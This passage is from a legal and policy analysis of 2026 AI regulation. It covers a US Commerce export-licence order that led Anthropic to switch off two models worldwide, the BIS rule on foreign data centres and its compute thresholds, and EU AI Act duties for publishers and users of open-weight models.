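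Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS can send one without publishing a rule or inviting comments. Anthropic needed a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. Commerce counted giving a foreign person access as one of these, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

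Commerce cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

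Neither ground depends on 4E091. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce could have relied on a list entry instead, and rejects the idea on the basis that BIS had rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The GAO decision shows that 4E091 was still on the list, but it would have been a poor fit anyway. It covered the transfer of weights, whereas Commerce wanted to stop people from using a service, which the Diffusion Rule had not restricted. The letter also required a licence for Anthropic's foreign employees, although the Diffusion Rule had exempted permanent staff.

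The grounds that Commerce did cite also had problems. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But section 744.22 is tied to named countries, while the letter applied to every foreign person, a scope the firm calls unprecedented. It was also unclear what item was being controlled, because US export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not identify one.

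### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The larger dispute was about remote access. Commerce's reading went against BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014, under which remote use alone is not an export. Mayer Brown also cites a 2011 opinion to the same effect. BIS still had all three on its website when Commerce sent the letter.

For users inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the concept of a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never saw the weights, the source code or the model's design. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that, under Commerce's reading, an export could occur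 while the model and the user were both in the United States.

Commerce's best argument is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities this way. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, access to the model begins to resemble a transfer of it. The Harvard essay responds that the EAR exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It would be odd to treat distillation, which is similarly laborious, as a release of the model.

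That reply works for foreigners inside the United States but is less useful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For users abroad, the older argument that the model never leaves the server is stronger.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the legal authority plausible and raised another theory, that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. The user plainly receives the answer, so there would be no doubt that it had been released. But this theory would justify requiring a licence only for those answers, not for two whole models. It would also apply to local models in a limited way. Someone who used a downloaded model to work out controlled design data and emailed the result to a colleague abroad might be exporting technology, but the export would be the email, not the running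 of the model.

Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items, as evidence against Commerce's position. It argues that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had that power. This is weak evidence at most, since legislators also write bills to settle doubts about existing law.

Harvard's essay suggests that Anthropic could also invoke the EAR's exclusion of published software, because Fable was widely available. This defence looks weak because the exclusion depends on people being free to pass the software on, and Anthropic had given the public access to a service but not to the files.

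Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority.

### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic could not tell on short notice which of its users were American. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that an account required little more than an email address, and Anthropic did not ask for users' nationality at registration. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because users can disguise their location with a commercial VPN and the order also covered foreigners in American offices. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide.

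The order also cut off some of the people who had built the models. Under the EAR, US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, wherever they were born, and many foreign-born engineers will be one or the other. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading US laboratories as high as 70 percent, but they overstate the order's effect when they conclude that it locked out most of the laboratories' own engineers.

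The order probably could not have kept the models' abilities from foreigners, even with perfect identity checks. R Street points out that the order did not stop an American from asking a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

Commerce lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply the model to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the public version, remained under the full requirement until 30 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model.

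The withdrawal left Commerce's legal claim unresolved. Mayer Brown warned in June that if BIS could treat remote access as an export, it could do the same to any company selling AI tools over the internet, especially tools that find security flaws. The firm suggested that it would be more orderly for BIS to identify the technical features that worried it and publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, so that developers would know what was controlled.

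The government had also limited a release through informal pressure, without a letter. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who identify the release as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, describe this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. The developer presented it as a short-term step towards a wider release.

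### What such an order could do about published weights

The day after Anthropic disabled its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this release, and a model that the city of Rio de Janeiro published a day later, as responses to the ban. Z.ai almost certainly did not train the model in a day, so at most it changed the timing and marketing. Its advertising was still accurate. If Legion LegalTech had been running GLM-5.2 on a server in its own office, a letter to the developer could not have cut off the company's access.

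If Commerce had sent Z.ai the same letter a week after the release, Section 744.22(b) would not have given it jurisdiction, because that section applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. Commerce would have had to rely on the statute alone, and would also have needed a way to enforce the order against a company in Beijing.

Z.ai could have willingly shut down its hosted service and deleted its download page, but neither that nor an order to Hugging Face would have affected the copies already on other people's machines. To stop people from using those copies, the government would have had to find each holder and have a law that applied to them. Officials have since threatened measures aimed specifically at Chinese open models, but these would face the same problem once people have the files.

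An American developer that has not yet published its weights is more exposed, because they are still subject to the EAR. An "is informed" letter could require the developer to get a licence before sending them to a foreign partner. Whether the letter could also forbid publication is an open question. Uploading the weights takes them out of the regulations, and the EAR contain no general licence requirement for publishing unclassified technology. Commerce might argue that its statutory power over emerging technologies lets it act before the upload. A developer would answer that this was a restraint on speech, and would have a better case than a company defending a paid service.

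### The November 2026 control on foreign data centres

Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips have been able to rent them in third countries. Before November 2026 US export controls did not prevent this, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and directed BIS to issue it, to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

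The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, when the sender knows they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, the most important of which is China. BIS decides applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial.

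This avoids the weakest point of the June letter because Commerce did not have to claim that renting a computer is an export. The export is the shipment of the chip, which needs a licence because of its end use, the rental. Wiley's alert accordingly concludes that BIS has narrowed, but not entirely abandoned, its old position on remote access.

This scheme is harder to apply to chips that have already arrived. If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever makes the transfer, such as the centre's owner or operator, needs a licence. A centre that was already serving such customers on 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That wording reads more like a warning that BIS will block the next shipment of chips than a finding that the current service is illegal. Morrison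 Foerster nevertheless thinks BIS made contestable claims elsewhere in the rule about whether past arrangements were legal.

BIS says the control is meant to keep this computing power from being used for the "training or running of advanced SI models". It therefore covers not only training but also inference, which the Diffusion Rule's guidelines for approved data centres had expressly allowed. The control applies whatever the model, so a Beijing company that rents a thousand Nvidia H100 chips in Johor to run an open-weight model is treated the same as one that uses them to train a secret model. BIS exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop.

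A separate part of the rule affects companies that want their own machines. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A hospital in São Paulo, for example, may download any open model, but its supplier needs a US licence to deliver the data-centre chips to run a large one.

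### How much hardware 12,000,000 TPP is

"Significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip speed. For a single chip:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The regulations take the highest result across the number formats that the chip supports. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 758 chips. The TPP figure is consistent with an earlier rule on chip exports to China, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security named the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed.

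The table compares this with smaller machines, using Nvidia's published speeds. The gaming card is an RTX 5090, among the fastest a private buyer could get in 2025. The 16 H200s are in the two servers that one user ran Kimi K3 on.

| Hardware | TPP | Share of the threshold | Number needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | about 6,700 | 0.06% | 1,790 |
| One H100 | about 15,800 | 0.13% | 758 |
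| Two servers with 16 H200s | about 253,000 | 2.1% | 48 pairs |

A home machine is therefore more than a thousand times too small for the control to apply. Even a large enough machine would be covered only if it were in a data centre supplying a company from one of the listed countries.

The threshold is fairly strict for training. If 758 H100s ran for a year on 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. Forty percent is a reasonable figure for a large training run. The total is just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a tenth of the old US threshold for weights.

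The 12,000,000 threshold is high for inference. A Chinese company could rent enough hardware in one foreign data centre to run 47 copies of Kimi K3 and stay below it. The company might also be able to rent more elsewhere, because BIS adds up the computing power in one data centre, or in several "linked" ones that share resources and balance work among themselves. Training one large model across many chips requires that kind of connection, but separate copies of a finished model can answer questions without exchanging data. A company that divided its inference among unconnected operators might therefore stay under the limit at each. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way computing power is added up to be key issues in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

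Graylin and Rosenwasser say that California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI safety, has been in force since January 2026 and that New York's RAISE Act follows in 2027. Both state laws bind the developers of frontier models, not people who only download and run them.

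## EU duties on those who publish a model

Publishing a model's weights took them outside US export control, but under the EU AI Act it makes the developer responsible for them. A company that releases a general-purpose model to Europeans must at least adopt a copyright policy and describe its training data. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

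The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Which models count

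The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many kinds of product. Because these criteria are hard to check, the Commission added a numerical indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. An unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it was trained with fewer than 10^23.

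The Commission chose 10^23 floating-point operations as typical for training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, a model of that size reaches this figure after about 17 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model, which fits on a modest graphics card, reaches it after about 2 trillion. Nearly every chat model that people run at home is therefore a general-purpose model under the Act.

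The second threshold is 10^25 training operations, above which the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. An 8-billion-parameter model would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach it, and a 27-billion-parameter model more than 60 trillion, so models small enough for a gaming computer will mostly stay below. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, crosses it after about 16 trillion tokens. The threshold falls roughly between models for a desktop and models for a server rack, although the Act does not mention hardware. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts the threshold at 70 billion parameters for leading Chinese models. This is wrong because the presumption depends on operations, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens stays below 10^25.

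The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The threshold may change, since the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

The EU count is more lenient than the US one for small models trained on text from larger ones. The US rule could add the operations used to train the larger model. The Commission leaves those out and adds only the operations used to generate the training text, including text the developer discarded, and only if the text isn't public. If a closed model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them, generating the text takes about 2 × 10^24 operations and training the small model takes about 5 × 10^23. The total is about 2.5 × 10^24, well below the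 EU line.

### When an upload makes the publisher a provider

The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository for direct download as one way of doing this. The provider is the developer who uploads the files, not the company that runs the repository. The developer's location makes no difference, so a Beijing company that uploads weights to a New York host has placed them on the EU market if people in the EU can download them.

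The term "commercial activity" leaves some cases unclear. A student who posts their own model as a hobby is arguably not placing it on the market. The Commission raised its general-purpose indicator after consultation, partly because several models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid service could hardly claim that this is not commercial activity.

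A publisher can avoid being the model's provider by excluding the EU, "in a clear and unequivocal way", from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The duties then fall on a company that did not train the model and may know little about its training data.

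All the versions that a developer derives from one large training run count as a single model. On the Commission's reading, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are probably one model, so Moonshot would update its existing paperwork rather than start again, and the operations for both would count toward one total. This approach also helps developers of older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model they placed on the market before 2 August 2025, and the Commission applies that deadline to the model's whole life, including later versions. A third party who compresses the weights and posts the result takes on none of these duties, and someone who trains the weights further becomes a provider only if the modification is very large.

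### What an open release escapes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page with the Act's text as amended to July 2026, contains the four basic duties listed in the first four rows of this table. The fifth row comes from Article 54 and the last from Article 55.

| Duty | Closed model below systemic risk | Qualifying open model below systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
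| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report incidents and keep it secure | No | No | Yes |

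Open publishers are exempt from the two documentation duties because anyone can examine a published model's weights and architecture, and the publisher must also explain how to use the model. Weights reveal little about which books and websites a developer trained on, or whether it respected copyright owners' opt-outs. The European Commission gives this as the reason open publishers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

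For a small publisher outside the EU, Article 54(6)'s exemption from appointing an EU representative may help more than the relief from documentation. A representative must check that the provider has done its paperwork, keep a copy for ten years after release, and answer the AI Office's requests. It must also resign and report the fact if it believes the provider is breaking the rules. Few firms would do this cheaply for a publisher they don't know that gives its models away. But if the publisher has no representative, the Commission has no one in the EU to contact on its behalf.

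### Two licences tested

To qualify for the exemption, a publisher must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The publisher must also make the weights, the architecture and information on usage public, and must not charge for the model in any form.

A permissive licence that asks users only to credit the developer and keep the copyright notice passes the licence test, but the release must also meet the other conditions. The publisher may sell optional support, or a premium version with more features, as long as the free version remains fully usable. It cannot require people to watch advertisements or buy maintenance to get the files. Collecting personal data from downloaders also counts as monetising the model, unless the publisher uses the data only for security. Uploading the weights alone would not qualify either,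 because the publisher must also provide usage information that covers at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limits, and what a developer needs to build it into a product.

A licence might add three conditions: companies with more than 100 million monthly users need separate permission, nobody may use the model's outputs to train a competing model, and military use is forbidden. The first condition alone would disqualify the licence, since the European Commission lists user-number limits among its examples of unacceptable restrictions. Requiring large companies to pay would also count as monetisation.

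The ban on training competitors almost certainly fails as well, because it protects the publisher's business rather than the public. The military ban is harder to judge. The Commission generally allows no restrictions on use beyond requirements to credit the developer and share on similar terms. It makes an exception for proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory safety terms on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on building biological weapons surely meets that test. A ban on every military use, including logistics and translation, might be too broad.

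US export controls depended only on whether people could pass the weights on, so a model under the same licence could well have fallen outside them. Failing the EU test has modest consequences. The publisher can still release the model, but it has to write two sets of documents and, if it is based outside the EU, hire a representative.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The exemption exists because publishing a model supports research and gives outsiders information that a closed developer would have to document for them. Neither benefit reduces the risk that a very capable model may help an attacker, and publication makes the model's safeguards easier to remove.

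A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may fall due before training starts. The provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model doesn't match "the most advanced models", a standard that rises as the field advances. The Commission accepts benchmark scores as evidence. An open model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might therefore avoid the systemic-risk classification if it performs far below the leading models, but its publisher carries the burden of proof and remains bound by the systemic-risk duties while the Commission decides. Safeguards built into the model don't count towards a rebuttal, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

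*Article 55* then imposes four duties. They were plainly easier to write for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

The publisher must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. A publisher of open weights can do all of this before release. It should presumably also have its staff train the safeguards out of a copy and test that copy, since a determined attacker would use a version without them.

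The publisher must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. The Commission expects it to do this throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks before key decisions. For an open model, the most important of these decisions is whether to upload the weights, because users don't have to install a corrected version published later. Before the upload, the publisher can still remove dangerous material from the training data, give defenders early access, or keep the weights private.

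The publisher must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Unlike a hosting company, it has no usage logs to search, so it learns of an incident only if someone tells it or the press reports it. It could require people to verify their identity before downloading, but this would identify only the first recipients. The Commission permits such checks even for exempt models if they are reasonable and non-discriminatory.

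Finally, the publisher must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. This protection matters a great deal before release, when someone could steal the weights ahead of the safety tests. The Commission counts the theft of weights as a serious incident. Once the developer has put the same weights on a public website, theft is no longer a risk because anyone can download them.

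Article 55 contains no separate rules for open models. A publisher that tested thoroughly, made a defensible decision to release and monitored public reports would have a good argument that it had complied, but the Act contains no explicit guarantee that this is enough.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code written by independent experts and accepted as adequate by the Commission and the member states. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

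By August 2025 the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included Mistral, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, all of which had published open-weight models. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No leading Chinese developer had signed by then.

Later reports are easy to misread because the EU has a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu reported in August 2026 that about 190 organisations had signed the labelling code, including Meta but not the Chinese model developers. Signing it does not commit a company to the code on general-purpose models, so Meta's signature does not mean it changed its position on that code.

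A developer that doesn't sign the general-purpose code must still obey the Act and show how it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. The European Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can expect the Commission to focus on whether it keeps its commitments, and any fine it receives may be lower. These benefits matter little to a publisher that doesn't expect the Commission ever to collect a fine from it.

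### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, request changes or withdrawal, and impose fines.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) supplies the procedural details. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for the weights, the source code and as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. If the model is open, the Commission can download the weights itself, but it would have to find suitable hardware and would still need the provider for training records and internal test results.

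According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up that earns €50 million a year, that would be 30 percent of its revenue.

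Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Steps such as an information request restart the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

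The procedural regulation also allows urgent interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order that keeps a model off the market. These measures require a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. They would be most useful against an open model in the days before its upload. An advance announcement like Moonshot's for K3.1 Pro would give the Commission some warning, and the duty to notify should give it more if the developer complies.

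The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about *Article 55*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients. It says some of the questions concerned copyright and went particularly to companies that had not published a training summary. Open publishers must publish that summary too, so some of them may have been among the recipients.

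Companies that build products on a model can also report its provider to the European Commission through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These reports may prove important because the Commission has few people to look for violations itself. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement that October.

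### A withdrawal order after wide release

Suppose a company in Paris publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. Five weeks later, researchers show that once someone has trained away its safeguards, it reliably helps with attacks on power stations. By then, people have downloaded the files 400,000 times, and volunteers have posted dozens of compressed versions.

The Commission first gathers evidence by downloading the model, repeating the researchers' tests and demanding the company's own evaluations. It may then open what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. A closed developer could offer to block the dangerous requests the same day, but the Paris company can promise only to change its hosted version and future releases.

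In urgent cases, the Commission can consider interim measures, but only if there is a likely infringement as well as a danger. A company that tested carefully but missed the problem may not have infringed the Act. The Commission could still use Article 93 to request withdrawal of the model, because that article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate".

The company complies by deleting the files from its repository page, shutting off its paid service and asking the host to remove copies on other accounts. The host may agree, but Article 93 gives the Commission power over providers only, and the host is not the provider of models that other people upload. A volunteer who re-uploads the weights is apparently not a provider either, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time.

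Recall is even harder. The Act defines it only for AI systems, as a measure aimed at getting a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. The company can publish a notice asking people to delete their copies, but it cannot disable a file on somebody else's disk and usually doesn't know who has one. In a report on Chinese open-weight models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that they are already widely used across the American economy and that much of the use is hard to track. It compared them with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which takes years and billions of dollars to remove. Copies of a model are harder to find than telecoms equipment, which is visible.

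The licence does little to help a publisher stop people from running a model it has already released. To get the open-source exemption, a company has to guarantee that it won't use its intellectual property to restrict use, which gives up the one legal claim it might have had against people who keep running the model. The exemption doesn't cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a cautious publisher of such a model could choose a licence that it can revoke, but it would then have to find the users and sue them.

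The Commission's remaining option is to fine the Paris company. A fine for failing to retrieve 400,000 copies would be hard to defend, because the Commission must show intent or negligence and keep the penalty proportionate. A fine for releasing the model without adequate testing would be easier to defend, though it could deter only future releases.

If the publisher is in Hangzhou, the Commission follows the same procedure but has less power to enforce it. A Chinese company that publishes a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative in the EU, who receives the Commission's letter and hands over documents. Failing to appoint one is another infringement, and the Commission then has to write to China. It can fine the company on its worldwide turnover, but courts in the member states enforce the fine and can reach only money and property in the EU. This gives a company that sells a paid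 service to Europeans a reason to comply, but one that only gives away weights can ignore the letter.

The Hangzhou company might instead announce that its model is no longer for European use. The European Commission discusses such exclusions for models first supplied outside the EU, so a publisher that has already placed its model on the EU market probably can't end its duties this way. Even if the company cooperates fully, Europeans can still get the files elsewhere.

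Some European customers would see that as an advantage. Huxiu links the growing European use of Chinese open models partly to the Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026, and reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. Companies that chose open weights to prevent foreign governments from cutting off their access have also made it hard for the EU to do so.

### The case for binding publishers

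The argument for putting duties on the publisher is that nobody else can carry them out as well. The publisher knows what data went into the model and how much computing power was used to train it. It can test the model once, before release, whereas thousands of downstream users would each have to repeat the tests with less money and information. It is also the last party that can change every future copy, for example by excluding instructions for making pathogens from the training data. Major publishers also release models repeatedly, so a penalty for one release can influence the next.

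Critics can answer that the duties lapse in practice once a model is released, which is when strangers start using it. This is largely true of incident reporting, security and recall, which all assume that the provider still controls the model. The lapse also favours publishers with no European business. Mistral has to take a €15 million fine seriously, while a competitor with no assets in the EU can treat compliance as optional, even though its model is just as easy to download there.

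The objection is much weaker against the duties a publisher performs before uploading a model. Copyright owners can use a training summary however many copies of the model exist. A company may delay a release because of what an honest evaluation finds, or hospitals and power companies may learn from it what to prepare for. These benefits depend on whether the AI Office reads the evaluations in time and whether Chinese developers submit them.

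## EU duties on those who run a downloaded model

A person who only downloads and runs a model has none of the duties that the EU AI Act places on publishers of general-purpose models, because those duties depend on supplying a model to others. The Act's rules on AI systems can apply to users, though a hobbyist at home has almost no duties under them. A shop with a chatbot must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, and a firm that uses AI to rank job applicants will have many duties from December 2027.

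Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, contains the relevant definitions. A developer becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market. The provider of an AI system can also be someone who does what the Act calls "putting into service", which can include private use, but the Act has no equivalent for models. A company could therefore run Kimi K3.1 Pro for its whole staff without becoming the model's provider, because it doesn't supply the model to anyone.

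The exceptions are a company that sells a product in the EU built on a model whose publisher has excluded the EU, and the rare user who does a great deal of further training on a model.

### When a model becomes a system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as text, predictions or decisions. A downloaded model is only a file of weights and cannot do this on its own. It becomes part of an AI system when the user adds a program to run the weights and a way to type in a question, so every working local set-up is an AI system.

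The Act assigns duties by role. A deployer is any person or organisation using an AI system "under its authority", except in personal non-professional activity. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), authority means taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. Authority doesn't require technical control, though someone who runs a model locally normally has that too. When employees use a system on their employer's instructions, only the employer is the deployer.

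The provider of a system develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use to a deployer "or for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company can therefore be a provider without supplying anything to outsiders. The Commission gives the example of an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and uses it under its own name. If that organisation also makes deepfakes with an in-house system, it is both provider and deployer and has the duties of each.

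Users outside the EU can also be deployers if people in the EU use the system's output. The Commission applies its labelling rules to foreign deployers who foresee such use, and gives posting a deepfake on the open internet as an example. An advertising agency in Ohio that runs a model in its own office could have EU duties, but not if the content reached Europe through channels it could neither foresee nor control.

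### The exclusions and their limits

The Act excludes personal use in both its definition of a deployer and Article 2(10), which exempts people using AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". The Commission treats an activity as professional if it brings a regular economic benefit or forms part of a business, a job or freelance work. The exclusion also does not cover someone who acts for a professional deployer, even if unpaid.

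Article 2(10) removes only the duties of deployers. In the Commission's example, a family that makes deepfakes for a personal Christmas card has no duty to label them, but the company that provided the image generator must still make it mark the pictures in a machine-readable form.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A psychologist could build a voice assistant from a downloaded model to test whether people can tell it from a human, and would not have to tell them at the start that it is an AI. If the university then used the same assistant to answer students' calls, the transparency rules would apply. Article 2(8) also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but not tests in real-world conditions.

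Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices or are subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. The transparency rules apply to systems that converse with people or generate text, images, audio or video, which is what most people download a general-purpose model to do. The exclusion is therefore more useful for something like an open-source spam filter.

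### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment affected users most by postponing the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026, when the timeline was updated.

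| Article | What it can require of a user | Applies from | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025 | Weaker duty since 27 July 2026 |
| 5 | Avoid prohibited uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | New bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| 25 | Take on a provider's duties after turning a system to a high-risk purpose | 2 December 2027 | Delay from 2 August 2026; more detail on the help that the original provider owes |
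| 26 | Oversee and monitor a high-risk system, keep its logs and inform people | 2 December 2027 | Delay from 2 August 2026 |
| 27 | Assess the effect of a high-risk system on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 | Delay from 2 August 2026; easier reuse of data-protection assessments |
| 50 | Disclose AI interactions, mark output and label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 for providers to add marking to systems already on the market |

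The 2027 date applies to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The date for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. In a small office, a short training session and a page of house rules would probably be enough.

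### Who provides a system that its user puts together

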